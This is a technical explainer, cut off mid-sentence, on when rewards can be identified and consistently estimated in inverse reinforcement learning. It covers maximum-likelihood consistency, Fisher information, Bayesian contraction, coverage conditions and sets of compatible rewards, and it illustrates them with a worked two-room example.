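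Adding a known reward can determine the scale of the unknown one. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that a person maximises the sum of an unknown personal reward, which stays the same across tasks, and a task reward that the observer knows. In the two rooms, an observer could add a reward of b for each step that begins in A. An optimal expert prefers B when b is below 1 and A when b is above 1, so trying different values of b reveals the difference between the rooms in the units of the known reward. The general procedure tests all states in parallel this way and reaches an accuracy of ε after a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. Only the first of these two results leaves the scale undetermined, although Cao and colleagues describe both that way.

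If someone else chooses the tasks, the guarantee no longer holds, because the same task might come up every time. Amin and colleagues instead bound the number of mistakes. The learner proposes a policy for each task and sees a demonstration only if its policy falls short of optimal by more than ε. Each mistake rules out some of the remaining rewards. The total number of mistakes is at most of order d² log(d/ε), but the learner can stop making them without ever identifying the reward.

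*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also lets the learner choose a sequence of environments, for cases where it can't ask the expert what to do in particular states.

### If the reward changes too

All these results assume that the unknown reward stays the same while the conditions change. The results for soft-optimal experts also assume that the observer knows each expert's discount factor and temperature.

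A discount factor belongs to the expert, so observing two of them usually means observing two people, who may want different things. Suppose the first expert in the two rooms has the true reward and γ = 0.5, but the second, with γ' = 0.9, values B at only 0.5. The second expert's log-odds of heading for B are 0.45. An observer who assumes a shared reward calculates D = (0.45 − 0.5)/0.4 = −0.125 and x = 0.5625, which gives the last row of this table:

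| Reward | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second expert | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inferred shared reward | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 | −0.13 |

The inferred reward reproduces both experts' policies exactly, although neither expert has that reward. This error is less likely in larger problems. Rolland and colleagues' random environments give 90 equations with rank 35, leaving 55 equations that two experts with different rewards would probably violate.

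The observer can keep the same expert and change the transitions, but the reward may then depend on where an action leads. Suppose an expert with γ = 0.5 gains 1 whenever it moves from A to B and loses 1 whenever it moves back, whichever action it uses. After the observer changes which action leads to which state, the expert still chooses the action that leads to B with probability 0.622. Only one reward of the form r(s,a), up to a constant, fits the behaviour both before and after the change, and it is 1 higher in B than in A for both actions. The observer would wrongly conclude that the expert is rewarded for being in B rather than for moving there.

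A task that ends avoids both problems, since the person and the environment stay the same and only the remaining time changes. But a worker near the end of a shift may be tired, which would change the reward for another hour of work.

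## When does an estimated reward converge to the true one?

A state-only reward, an anchor action or a second expert can make the reward unique for an observer who knows the expert's exact policy. With finitely many recordings, the observer has to estimate the reward, and the estimate may not approach the true reward as the number of recordings grows, even if that reward is unique. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable.

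### The consistency theorem

Let r_θ be a family of candidate rewards with parameters θ, and let π_θ be the soft-optimal policy for r_θ, with the transition probabilities, γ and λ known. The average log-likelihood of n recordings is

L_n(θ) = (1/n) Σ log π_θ(a|s), with the sum over every recorded step.

The transition probabilities also affect how probable a recording is, but they don't depend on θ, so we can leave them out. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the value of θ that maximises L_n. It converges to the true value θ\* with probability one under five conditions:

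- The model is correct, so the expert follows π_θ\* for some θ\* in the family.
- The parameter is identified, so no other θ gives the same policy in the states that the recordings reach.
- The set of allowed parameters is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- The probabilities π_θ(a|s) vary continuously with θ.
- The recordings are independent, or they form one long ergodic trajectory, whose long-run averages don't depend on where it starts.

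The proof compares L_n with its expected value L, which is what L_n would become with unlimited recordings. The first step shows that L has its only maximum at θ\*. Because the expert really follows π_θ\*, the gap L(θ\*) − L(θ) is the expected sum, over the steps of a recording, of

Σ π_θ\*(a|s) log(π_θ\*(a|s)/π_θ(a|s)), with the sum over actions.

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies agree in state s and positive otherwise. Identification then ensures that the gap is zero only at θ\*.

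The second step shows that L_n approaches L. For any fixed θ, this follows from the law of large numbers because the recordings are independent. For one long trajectory, the ergodic theorem gives the same result. But the maximiser of L_n changes as data arrive, so L_n must approach L uniformly over θ. Compactness and continuity guarantee this, since a finite grid of parameters then approximates all the others. They also keep the rewards bounded, so a soft-optimal expert takes every action with at least some fixed positive probability, and the logarithm stays bounded too.

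Finally, consider all the parameters at a distance of at least ε from θ\*. On this set L has a maximum, again by compactness and continuity, and that maximum is lower than L(θ\*) by some η > 0. Once L_n is within η/2 of L everywhere, every θ in the set satisfies

L_n(θ) < L(θ) + η/2 ≤ L(θ\*) − η/2 < L_n(θ\*).

The estimate therefore lies within ε of θ\*. Since ε can be as small as we like, θ̂ converges to θ\*.

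Independent recordings can be short as long as their number grows. In *Problem Set 0*, Rust (2013) has economics students show that the maximum-likelihood estimate of the transition parameters is consistent when the number of periods is fixed and the number of people grows. An observer who doesn't know the transitions can estimate them this way and insert the estimates into the likelihood for the reward. The soft-optimal policy depends continuously on the transition probabilities, so the error from this first stage also vanishes.

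The same theory applies to policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) relies on it to estimate the policy parameters of an agent that is still learning. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two textbook theorems to show that a fitted policy is consistent and has a limiting normal distribution. In both cases, only the policy parameters have to be identified, so they can be estimated consistently even when many rewards fit.

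### The two rooms with a state-only reward

In the two-room example, assume a state-only reward and let d be the reward in B minus the reward in A. The log-odds of heading for B are 0.5d in either room. If a fraction p̂ of the recorded choices head for B, the maximum-likelihood estimate is twice the observed log-odds:

d̂ = 2 log(p̂/(1 − p̂)).

If the demonstrator heads for B in 640 of 1,000 choices, the estimate d̂ is 1.15. As the number of recorded choices grows, p̂ approaches 0.622 and d̂ approaches the true difference of 1.

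A second theorem gives the typical size of the error. If θ\* is not on the edge of the allowed set, the likelihood is smooth, and the Fisher information matrix I is invertible, then √n(θ̂ − θ\*) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance I⁻¹, a property called asymptotic normality. Fisher information measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves at its peak, and it equals the variance of the slope of a single observation's log-probability.

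In the two rooms, each choice contributes information of

0.5² × 0.622 × 0.378 ≈ 0.0588.

The standard error of d̂ after N choices is therefore about 1/√(0.0588N), which is 0.13 after 1,000 choices and 0.013 after 100,000. The choices can all come from one long recording, because the expert heads for B with the same probability from both rooms and its successive choices are therefore independent.

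Both theorems describe the limit of infinite data, and it can take a very large sample to get close to that limit. At λ = 0.05 the expert heads for A only about once in 22,000 visits, so there is a 0.96 probability that 1,000 choices would include no step toward A. The likelihood would then keep rising as d increases, and the estimate would be whatever upper bound the observer had placed on d to satisfy the compactness assumption.

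### What happens without identification

To see the effect of dropping the state-only assumption, consider a family of rewards with two parameters. Heading for B earns x from either room, and any step that begins in B earns a further d:

| Room | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | x |
| B | d + x | d |

The true reward has x = 0 and d = 1, and the rival reward has x = 1 and d = −1. The log-odds of heading for B are x + 0.5d in both rooms, so the likelihood depends only on that sum. Unlimited data narrow the estimate only to the line x + 0.5d = 0.5, where every point fits equally well.

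Most of the consistency proof still works, but the expected log-likelihood now has a set of maximisers instead of a single one, so the last step shows only that the estimate approaches this set. The estimate need not approach any particular member of the set, as Cao and colleagues' six runs showed.

The Fisher information shows the same failure. For one choice, the matrix is

0.235 × [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.25],

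where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying it by the direction (1, −2), which leads from the true reward to the rival, gives zero. This happens along every shaping direction in any MDP, because the log-probability of every recording has zero slope in that direction, and the variance of the slope is zero too. The matrix then has no inverse, and the theorem gives no standard error for x or d separately.

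Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the error in the reward parameters with the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss, because the loss's curvature shows which directions the data identify. An error along a flat direction counts as zero. In the two-parameter family, the rival reward would therefore have zero error, so a guarantee that this error vanishes covers only the directions in which the loss curves.

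### Rust's nested fixed-point estimator

Economists had a consistent estimator of this kind before machine-learning researchers took up the problem. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes* (Rust, 1985) set out the statistical theory, and the 1988 journal version covers the limiting normal distribution and the nested fixed point algorithm. This appears to be the first such result for the soft-optimal model.

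The algorithm has two nested loops. The outer loop sets a value of θ. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for r_θ, which gives the policy π_θ and the likelihood of the recordings. The outer loop then adjusts θ to raise the likelihood, and both loops repeat until the likelihood can't be raised any further.

Rawat and Rust explain why standard theory applies. If the reward varies smoothly with θ, the implicit function theorem implies that the solution of the soft Bellman equation does too, which makes the policy and the likelihood smooth. The estimator is therefore asymptotically efficient under the usual conditions, meaning that no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in the limit.

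Solving the inner problem repeatedly takes a lot of computation, because the number of operations in each step of the usual method is proportional to the cube of the number of states. Hotz and Miller's 1993 method first estimates the policy from observed frequencies. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer then solves a few linear systems just once. Errors in the estimated policy carry over to the reward estimate, making it noisier. Aguirregabiria and Mira's later method alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy, and if it converges, it gives the same estimate as Rust's. The three methods differ in computation and noise, but they all approach the same reward when it is identified.

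Identification has to come from the form of r_θ. Rawat and Rust note that researchers often assume a known form with fewer parameters than the policy has free probabilities. Having fewer parameters does not guarantee identification. In the table above, the rewards with x = t and d = 1 − 2t form a family with one parameter, while the policy has two free probabilities. The likelihood is still the same for every t, because changing t only shapes the reward.

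The theorem also concerns the global maximum of the likelihood, and a search may stop at a local maximum instead. Wald (1948), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate of an Unknown Parameter*, showed that for dependent observations, under certain restrictions, at least one root of the equation setting the likelihood's slope to zero is consistent. This does not guarantee that an algorithm will find that root if there are several.

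Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when transitions are random, maximising the likelihood over rewards is in general a nonconvex problem, so it may have several local solutions. They compare it with min-max IRL, which looks for the reward under which the expert's recorded total falls least short of the best attainable total, including the entropy bonus. This problem is convex for rewards that are weighted sums of features, so every local solution is global.

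The two methods have the same solutions when data are unlimited, and also on finite data if transitions are deterministic. Otherwise their losses differ by the average, over recordings, of a sum of terms

V(s') − E[V(s')|s,a],

one for each transition, plus a similar term for the starting state. Each term measures how lucky the expert was. If chance took the expert to room B unusually often, min-max IRL would treat some of that luck as evidence that B is valuable, while maximum likelihood would look only at the choices. Luck averages out as recordings accumulate, so the difference disappears in the limit.

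### A consistency claim for mean-field games

A consistency theorem does not necessarily rule out wrong rewards. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies large populations of identical agents, such as vehicles in traffic. A mean-field game simplifies such a population by letting each agent respond to the distribution of all agents' states rather than to every other agent individually. In equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to that distribution, and the policy also produces the distribution.

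Their estimator uses the function

ℒ(ω) is the average total reward that r_ω gives the recorded agents, minus the most that any policy could earn under r_ω against the same population.

With unlimited data, ℒ(ω) is zero if the recorded behaviour is an equilibrium under r_ω and negative otherwise. Chen and colleagues describe the maximiser of ℒ as an asymptotically consistent estimator of the true parameter. The theorem itself is that, with probability one as the sample grows, ℒ(ω) = 0 has a root equal to the true parameter.

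The three-line proof uses the law of large numbers to show that the estimated population distribution converges to the true one. In the limit, ℒ(ω) is zero exactly when the recorded behaviour is an equilibrium under r_ω. The recorded behaviour is an equilibrium under the true reward, so the true parameter is a root of ℒ. These steps are correct, but they don't rule out other roots, which a consistency proof would have to do.

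There are usually other roots, such as the zero reward if the family contains it. In the two-room example with an optimal expert, every state-only reward with r(B) ≥ r(A) is a root of the corresponding function. Choosing a root that attains the maximum doesn't identify the true reward, because all these rewards attain the maximum.

Chen and colleagues note in their problem setup that several rewards may be feasible, and they accept any reward that explains the demonstrations. They evaluate an inferred reward by the behaviour, population distribution and returns it produces. This test suits their purpose, but it cannot distinguish the true reward from another root that leads to the same behaviour.

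### What a Bayesian posterior converges to

Bayesian IRL starts with a prior distribution over rewards and updates it using the demonstrations. Its counterpart to consistency is posterior contraction, which means that the updated distribution concentrates around the true reward as the number of demonstrations grows.

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) prove what they describe as the first asymptotic guarantee of this kind for Bayesian IRL. Their method, kernel density Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (KD-BIRL), is meant for settings such as medicine, where demonstrations of a new task are scarce but recordings exist from earlier tasks with known rewards. It estimates an action's probability under a candidate reward from what experts did under similar rewards, giving the most weight to the most similar rewards.

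The theorem assumes a compact set of rewards and a prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, where "neighbourhood" refers to rewards that produce nearly the same data. It concludes that, for any ε > 0, the posterior probability of the set

{R : the data distributions under R and the true reward differ by less than ε}

approaches one. The distance is between distributions of states and actions, and two rewards that always produce the same data count as equivalent. The proof treats each class of equivalent rewards as a single point, so that every point has its own data distribution, and then applies a theorem that Lorraine Schwartz published in 1965. Merging the classes makes the parameter identified by construction. The posterior contracts to the class that contains the true reward, and the theorem doesn't say how fast.

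Within the class, the posterior keeps the relative weights of the prior, because each recording is equally likely under every member. Suppose an observer of the two-room expert uses the two-parameter family above, with independent standard normal priors for x and d. After unlimited data, the observer knows that x + 0.5d = 0.5. The posterior means are x = 0.4 and d = 0.2, but the true values are 0 and 1. The standard deviation of d is still 0.89, compared with 1 under the prior.

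Reporting a single reward from the posterior doesn't solve this. The first Bayesian IRL method returned the posterior mean, according to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015). Choi and Kim later showed that the optimal policy for this mean can contradict the expert's behaviour, because the average includes many rewards that don't fit that behaviour. They proposed the most probable reward instead. With unlimited data from a soft-optimal expert, the mean fits, since any average of compatible rewards is compatible. But the mean and the most probable reward then both depend on the prior. If the observer above had used Laplace priors, which peak at zero, the most probable reward would have x = 0.5 and d = 0.

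The *KD-BIRL* theorem also requires strong conditions. Its proof first takes the amount of data from earlier tasks to infinity, then the number of demonstrations of the new task. It assumes that the earlier tasks cover the space of possible rewards and that the probability of the data varies smoothly with the reward. The smoothness assumption fails for a perfectly optimal expert in a small discrete environment, because the expert's policy changes abruptly at rewards where two actions are equally good.

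The experiments use far fewer tasks. In a four-state grid, Mandyam and colleagues used two earlier tasks, each with a reward of 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. With the Gaussian weights they describe, a candidate reward affects the estimated likelihood only through the difference between its values in those two states. Under their uniform prior, the formula therefore provides no information about the other two states. This seems to conflict with their finding that the posterior concentrates around the true reward, and the theorem cannot explain that finding with only two earlier tasks. In a 25-state grid, they report that the posterior mean led the agent to the right corner but was wrong in some other states.

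### How an estimator can miss an identified reward

Even when the assumptions make the reward unique, an estimator can converge to a different reward if the true one doesn't optimize the estimator's objective. The squared temporal-difference error is one common cause.

Some methods avoid modelling the transitions by penalising violations of the Bellman equation, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')|s,a]. A recording shows only one next state s', so it is tempting to replace the expected value with V(s') and minimise the squared difference. Kang shows that the expected value of this squared temporal-difference error is

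(squared Bellman error) + γ² Var(V(s')|s,a).

The variance depends on the function being fitted, so minimising the sum favours value functions that vary too little between possible next states. Kang calls the extra term double-sampling bias, because two independent next states from the same state and action would be enough to remove it. More recordings of single next states don't reduce it.

To see the size of the problem in the two-room example, suppose each action has the opposite effect 10% of the time. The expert then heads for B with log-odds of 0.4. Suppose also that the observer has unlimited recordings and correctly assumes that staying earns 0 in A and 1 in B. The policy and these two anchors identify the reward, and the true value difference D = V(B) − V(A) is 1.

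The observer now estimates V by minimising the squared temporal-difference error of the anchor actions, with equal weight on the two rooms. For the best overall level of V, the squared Bellman errors add up to 0.18(D − 1)². In each room the next state's value has variance 0.09D², so the two variance terms add 2 × 0.25 × 0.09D² = 0.045D². The sum

0.18(D − 1)² + 0.045D²

is smallest at D = 0.8. Computing the rewards for switching from this value function gives 0.14 in A and 0.86 in B, when the true values are 0 and 1. Applying the same calculation to all four actions gives the true reward shaped by a potential of 0.1 in A and −0.1 in B. The inferred reward therefore reproduces the expert's policy exactly, and a test of behaviour in the same environment would not reveal the error.

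With deterministic transitions the variance is zero, so the problem disappears. In a small random environment, the observer can estimate the expected next value directly from repeated visits. For larger environments, Rawat and Rust describe a correction by Antos and colleagues that fits a separate function to the expected next value and uses it to subtract the variance. Another remedy computes V(s') from an earlier estimate and holds it fixed during each round of fitting, so the variance no longer affects which Q fits best.

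The original maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, also has problems with random transitions. In the form that Kang gives, the probability of a whole trajectory is proportional to the probability of its transitions times the exponential of its total reward. This agrees with the soft-optimal expert when transitions are deterministic. When they are random, the model gives too much probability to trajectories with lucky transitions, as if the expert could control which transitions occur.

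Suppose an expert chooses once between a safe option that pays 1 and a gamble that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. At λ = 1, a soft-optimal expert takes each option half the time because their expected rewards are equal. The trajectory model gives the safe option a weight of e ≈ 2.72 and the gamble a weight of (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.19, so it predicts that the expert gambles 61% of the time. It also predicts that the gamble pays off 88% of the times it is taken.

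Suppose an observer knows the gamble's possible rewards and wants to infer the reward of the safe option. The expert's policy identifies this reward, which is 1. But an observer who fits the trajectory model to unlimited recordings must match a choice frequency of one half, and so infers a safe reward of log 4.19 ≈ 1.43. For small gambles, the error is roughly half the variance of the gamble's reward, so it grows with the stakes.

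Rawat and Rust describe this as a risk-seeking bias and trace it to the entropy of trajectories, which includes the randomness of the environment. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues replaced trajectory entropy with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the expert's choices. Maximising causal entropy leads to the soft Bellman equation and gives the correct safe reward of 1 in the gamble.

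## Which states and actions must the demonstrations cover?

An observer can learn the expert's policy only in the states that the expert visits, so even a consistent estimator of the policy gives no information about the other states. Collecting more demonstrations helps with states that the expert visits rarely, but not with states that it never visits.

### One long recording or many short ones

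Under the accessibility condition that Cao and colleagues use, a soft-optimal expert can get from any state to any other. From any state, it therefore has at least some fixed positive chance of taking any given action in any given state within the next |S| steps. An endless recording contains infinitely many stretches of |S| steps, so with probability one it contains every state–action pair infinitely often. In the two-room example at λ = 1, the expert stays in A on 14% of its steps, stays in B on 39%, and switches rooms on 24% in each direction.

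*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger assumption that the influence of the starting point fades geometrically. The mixing time measures how long this takes, and the paper's error bounds depend on the number of steps divided by the mixing time. But a short mixing time does not guarantee good coverage. In the two rooms, the starting point stops mattering after two steps at any temperature, yet at λ = 0.05 the expert is in A only about once in 22,000 steps.

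Accessibility fails if the expert can enter a state but not leave it. Suppose room B has no exit. At λ = 1 the expert then leaves A with probability 0.550 at each step, so an endless recording that begins in A contains fewer than two choices on average. If the reward is state-only, the exact policy would determine the difference in reward between the rooms, but no estimator based on a single recording can converge to it, because the expert makes no more choices after entering B.

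Many short recordings that start in A would solve this problem, since each contains at least one choice there, but they must be long enough to reach the other states. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that recordings with at least as many steps as there are states can include any state that the expert reaches from a fixed start. This is because a shortest route never visits the same state twice.

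But frequent visits don't always determine a state's reward. Suppose every recording begins in a hallway, from which the agent enters A or B and never comes back. A million recordings would give an accurate estimate of the policy in the hallway. But adding 7 to the reward for both hallway actions wouldn't change that policy, because the agent collects the 7 exactly once whether it enters A or B. Cao and colleagues use this argument to show that the reward can't be unique up to a constant if the expert never returns to its starting state. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state doesn't help, because no state leads to the hallway, so it is not linked to any other state.

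### States that the expert never reaches

If we add a third room behind a locked door to the two-room example, its reward could be anything. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, gives the general result for soft-optimal experts in tasks with a fixed number of steps. Two rewards lead to the same distribution of demonstrations if and only if they differ by potential shaping plus a change on events that have probability zero under the expert's behaviour.

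To see why, suppose two rewards lead to the same recordings. Their policies must then agree wherever the expert goes, so the rewards differ there only by shaping, as they did when we knew the policy everywhere. The rewards can differ in any way at all other states and actions, because no plan from the given start collects the rewards there.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, in a given environment, the same events have probability zero for every soft-optimal expert. In a finite environment, the starting states and the transitions alone therefore determine which states the expert can reach. The observer can list the unreachable states before recording any demonstrations. Changing the reward or raising the temperature would not make the expert visit them, but changing the starting states might. An optimal expert also avoids reachable states that it does not value, so the states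 it never visits depend on the reward too.

An assumption about the reward can sometimes make up for missing visits. Suppose the observer of the two rooms knows the transitions, assumes a state-only reward and sees only choices made in B. The log-odds of staying there are 0.5 at λ = 1, so V(B) − V(A) = 1. Both rooms lead to the same two places, so their rewards also differ by 1. The observer has therefore learned how A's reward compares with B's without seeing any choices in A.

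*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to many related tasks, some of which lack recordings in some states. Its coverage coefficient is positive when any error allowed by the assumed shared structure would change the policy in at least one observed task-state pair. The shared structure then determines the policy in the unobserved pairs, but the recordings cannot be used to test whether the structure holds there.

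### What rare actions cost

Recovering the reward requires λ log π(a|s) for each action, and log π(a|s) is hard to estimate when the action is rare. If the demonstrations contain such an action k times, the estimate of its log-probability has a standard error of about 1/√k. A hundred occurrences give an error of about 0.1, however many times the expert chose other actions.

Belomestny and colleagues give a lower bound on how rare an action can be. If the best and worst actions in a state differ in Q value by at most Γ, a soft-optimal expert takes each of them with probability at least

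1/(1 + (|A| − 1)e^(Γ/λ)).

In the two rooms, Γ is 0.5, and because there are only two actions, the worse one has exactly this probability. At λ = 0.05, it therefore takes about 2.2 million choices to record 100 moves toward A.

Each of those moves is very informative, though. Assume again that the reward is state-only and that the observer knows λ, and let p be the probability of heading for A. The estimated difference between the rooms is 2λ times the log-odds of heading for B, so after N choices its standard error is about

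2λ/√(Np(1 − p)).

The following table shows how many choices bring this down to 0.01, when the true difference is 1.

| Temperature λ | Probability of heading for A | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | 170,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.269 | 51,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.076 | 23,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0067 | 60,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 22,000 | 2.2 million |
| 0.025 | 1 in 485 million | 12 billion |

The best expert to learn from makes a mistake about once in 13 choices. At higher temperatures, when choices are more random, the reward has less influence on what the expert does, and at lower temperatures the expert makes too few mistakes to estimate how often they occur.

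An almost optimal expert reveals little more than an optimal one until the demonstrations include a mistake. If 1,000 choices at λ = 0.05 include no move toward A, the observer can be 95% confident that the probability of such a move is below 0.003, and therefore that B is worth at least 0.58 more than A. The data give no upper limit on this difference, and 10,000 choices without a mistake would raise the lower limit only to 0.81.

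The problem is worse if the reward may depend on the action, because the observer then has to estimate the policy in each room separately. The expert must first go to A by mistake and then make a second mistake by staying there. At λ = 0.05, the expert stays in A about once in 485 million steps of a long recording. If every recording started in A, it would take only about 22,000 recordings to see this once.

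The choice of anchor action matters for the same reason. Suppose the observer knows the reward for staying in each room and uses it as the anchor. When γ = 0.5, an error in λ log π(stay|A) causes an error twice as large in V(A), which affects the inferred rewards for switching in both rooms. If the observer instead knows the reward for switching in A, the error affects only the inferred reward for staying in A. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) includes this requirement in a general error bound, with a policy of known average reward replacing the anchor action. The expert must take that policy's actions often enough, and the recordings must cover the states that policy would visit. Those states must also cover the ones the expert reaches one step later.

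Some guarantees seem to be little affected by rare actions because of how they measure error. Belomestny and colleagues assume that every candidate policy gives each action a probability of at least α, and their bound depends on α only through its logarithm. But they weight the error at each state–action pair by how often the expert produces that pair. At λ = 0.05, staying in A has a weight of about two in a billion, so even a very wrong reward there would add little to the measured error.

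### Concentrability

In offline IRL, the observer must learn from a fixed set of recordings. Most of the theory covers optimal experts in tasks of H steps, where the observer has to estimate the transitions. The data may come from the expert, or from another policy, called the behaviour policy, with the expert's choices added as labels.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, state their coverage assumption in terms of an evaluation policy, which is the policy whose value the inferred reward should get right. Let d_eval(s,a) be the probability that this policy is in state s and takes action a at a given step, and let d_data(s,a) be the same probability for the behaviour policy. Single-policy concentrability requires that

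(1/(H|S|)) Σ d_eval(s,a)/d_data(s,a) ≤ C\*,

where the sum runs over steps, states and actions. If the evaluation policy ever does something that the behaviour policy never does, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee does not apply. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, contrasts this with all-policy coverage, under which the data must include everything that any policy could reach. That is much harder to satisfy.

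For example, suppose a soft-optimal agent collected the data in the two rooms and the evaluation policy always stays in A. The ratio for staying in A, computed from long-run frequencies, is about 7 if the agent's temperature was 1 and about 485 million if it was 0.05.

Zhao and colleagues estimate the rule that generates all the rewards compatible with an optimal expert, rather than the true reward itself. In this rule, any value function V fixes the reward for the expert's actions, and every other action loses some amount L(s,a) ≥ 0. Their method replaces the transition probabilities with observed frequencies and subtracts a penalty that is larger where there are fewer observations. The evaluation policy then has nearly the same value under the estimated reward as under the exact one, for every V and L at once. For an error of ε, the method needs at most on the order of H⁴|S|²C\*/ε² recordings,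 up to logarithms and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. They also prove that any method needs a number of recordings proportional to C\* in the worst case.

When the observer sees only the expert's sampled actions, the general theorem also assumes that any action the expert takes has probability at least Δ. Without this minimum, an action the expert takes once in a million visits looks like one it never takes, and the rule would wrongly subtract a loss for it.

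If all the data come from the expert and the evaluation policy is the expert's own, C\* = 1 is enough, but the theorem then covers the inferred reward only along the expert's path. In the two rooms, if an optimal expert starts in B, that includes only the reward for staying in B. The observer still doesn't know which V and L belong to the true reward. If the learner can explore for itself and ask what the expert would do, Zhao and colleagues obtain a guarantee for all policies at once, with the number of actions in place of C\*.

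Some methods make an assumption about actions that the demonstrations don't cover. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers several imperfect demonstrators and describes a rule that any action none of them takes in a given state must be worse than the best action there by at least a chosen margin δ. The rule may be sensible if the demonstrators knew about the action and avoided it, but if they never had the chance to try it, the inferred penalty comes entirely from the analyst's choice of δ.

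### What remains when coverage is partial

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) object that the usual definition of a compatible reward, which Zhao and colleagues also use, requires the expert's policy to be optimal even in states it never reaches. They require only that the expert earn the highest possible expected total reward from its starting states. The observer then doesn't need to know what the expert would do in states it never reaches, but does need to know where the actions the expert didn't take would have led. If the data don't include this, even infinitely many recordings can't determine the set of compatible rewards.

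Lazzati and colleagues therefore bound that set from inside and outside with two sets that the observer can learn. The inner set contains the rewards that explain the expert's behavior under every transition law consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those that explain it under at least one. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter bounds can be learned from the same data.

Suppose we use discounting instead of a fixed horizon in the two rooms, and the observer's only data show an optimal expert who starts in B and always stays. The true reward is in the inner set. A reward of 100 in A and 1 in B is only in the outer set. It doesn't fit the real rooms, but it would fit if both actions in B kept the agent there, and the observer can't rule that out from the recordings. The earlier reward that gives 1.4 or 2 in A, and 1 or 0.4 in B, is also only in the outer set, although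 it does fit the real rooms. The observer can't tell which of these two rewards is compatible.

The number of expert recordings needed doesn't depend on the desired accuracy ε, since one visit to each state is enough. If the expert reaches some state in one recording out of 1,000, about 3,000 recordings give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The amount of transition data, however, has to grow like 1/ε². With finite data, a more cautious version of the algorithm returns an inner set that lies inside the true set and an outer set that contains it, with high probability. It can then classify a proposed reward as compatible, incompatible or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues tried this on recordings of highway driving.

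They also prove that, with data from a deterministic expert alone, every reward in the inner set must give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. An action nobody has recorded might lead to exactly the same next states as the expert's action, and then only the immediate reward could explain the choice. For example, if a student studies every evening, going out might lead to the same exam results, so the observer cannot be sure that a reward on which going out is more enjoyable fits the recordings. The inner set therefore excludes the kind of explanation that makes IRL more useful than copying, in which the expert gives up something now for something better later.

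The restriction no longer applies to an action once the observer knows that it leads somewhere different. The observer can learn this from recordings of any agent, not just the expert, because the transitions are the same whoever takes the action.

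## What can be estimated when many rewards fit, and how fast?

When many rewards fit the expert's behaviour, more demonstrations can't identify the true one, but an estimator can still converge to a target that is defined even when the reward isn't unique. One such target is the whole set of compatible rewards, and another is a single member of that set chosen by a fixed rule. Researchers have proved convergence rates for both. Each rate measures how fast the estimate approaches its target, which may be far from the true reward.

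### The distance between two sets of rewards

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, studied how errors in the estimated policy and transitions affect the set of rewards compatible with an optimal expert. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the error in the whole set with the Hausdorff distance. Let R be the true set, let R̂ be the estimated one, and let |r − r̂| be the largest difference between two rewards in any entry. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of these two numbers:

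- the maximum over r in R of the minimum over r̂ in R̂ of |r − r̂|
- the maximum over r̂ in R̂ of the minimum over r in R of |r − r̂|

It is small only if every compatible reward is close to some estimated reward and every estimated reward is close to some compatible one.

In the two-room example with an optimal expert and state-only rewards between −1 and 1, the compatible rewards are those with r(B) ≥ r(A). If an observer reports only the reward of −1 in A and 1 in B, the Hausdorff distance between the reported and compatible sets is 2, because a reward of 1 in both rooms is also compatible and differs from the reported one by 2 in A. If the observer instead reports every reward between −1 and 1, the report includes every compatible reward, but also the incompatible reward of 1 in A and −1 in B. The nearest compatible reward to that one is 0 in both rooms, so the distance is 1.

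*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses only half of this definition. It bounds the distance from an estimated reward to the nearest compatible one by a constant times the most that optimal behaviour can fall short under any estimated reward. The observer who reports a single compatible reward has zero error by that measure.

### When small errors stay small

A useful estimate of the set requires that small errors in the transitions lead to small errors in the set. Metelli and colleagues proved this in 2023 for tasks of H steps without discounting, where rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may differ from step to step. Every compatible reward then has the form

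r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s')|s,a] − L_h(s,a),

where V is any function of the state and step that is zero after the last step, and L ≥ 0 is again the loss for actions that the expert doesn't take.

To find a nearby reward in the estimated set, keep V and L and replace the true transition probabilities with the estimated ones. Each entry of the reward then changes by at most

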